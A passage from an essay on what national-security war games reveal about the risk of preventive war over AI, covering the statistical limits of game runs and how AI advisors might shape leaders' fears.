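The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials in the early 1960s, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Games are useful because other players can suggest those things, and because they show how people justify a choice. The CSIS players, for example, argued that they should hit harder because they knew less. Another example is a full-day exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office held with a think tank in the spring of 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on that day's work by officials, academics and business people, and lists war between AI superpowers among the risks. This shows that informed people can imagine such a war, but it doesn't show that they expect one.

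War games are a poor guide to how often leaders would choose an option. If ten independent runs of a game ended without an attack, the true rate of attack among such players could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. More runs would narrow that range, but players would still lose nothing if a simulated city burned, and some would still attack because they want to see what happens. Girven describes RAND's games as a way to practise for crises and to bring structured feedback to a subject that is still largely speculative, which is a more realistic aim than prediction.

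The designers also choose the crisis. If players attacked in one game in five, the game would suggest a 20 percent risk of attack once such a crisis had begun. If the crisis had a 2 percent chance of occurring in a given year, the yearly risk of an attack arising from it would be 0.4 percent, but the game does not help estimate the 2 percent.

### From AI supremacy to better advice

Most of these scenarios concern AI that would transform an economy and an army, rather than a better advisor. On three of the four variables that Burdette and Demelash use, preventive war over an advisor gap looks even less likely than preventive war over AGI. A lead in advice would probably shift power much less than AGI would, and the rival might not notice it. Bombing a data centre would be a poor way to remove an advisor that can run elsewhere, and war between two nuclear powers would be just as destructive.

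The fourth variable, whether a leader thinks conflict is inevitable, differs from the others because an AI advisor may be the source of that belief. If the advisor puts the chance of war within ten years at 80 percent, the leader has a reason to fight early regardless of who leads in AI. The same advisor may also estimate how fast the rival is gaining and whether a strike would succeed. The RAND scenarios include leaders' fear of a rival's AI but leave out how advice from their own AI shapes what they fear.

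Weisiger comes closest to discussing advice directly. He doubts that better and faster decisions would be enough to win a major war, and he concludes that preventive and pre-emptive attacks should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers agree. The risk therefore again depends on what leaders believe about AI, and his argument can change those beliefs only if they read it and trust it over their own advisors.

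Cyber games are less relevant to advice. Red Kraken's last move, corrupting the data behind American decisions, would degrade an advisor, but the players were protecting cargo schedules, not a forecast of China's intentions. Players may also fear a rival that can disrupt ports because of the damage it can do rather than how well it understands them.

CSIS acknowledges that its 2023 experiment needs more players and more levels of AI capability. Adding a third group that faces a rival with better AI would let the experiment test the effect of an advisor gap. The players would also need the option of a settlement, with Purple's response depending on what they offered. CSIS would need about 63 players in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups. That makes 189 in all, more than six times as many experienced officials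 and analysts as it recruited in 2023. They would have to answer separately instead of in shared rooms.
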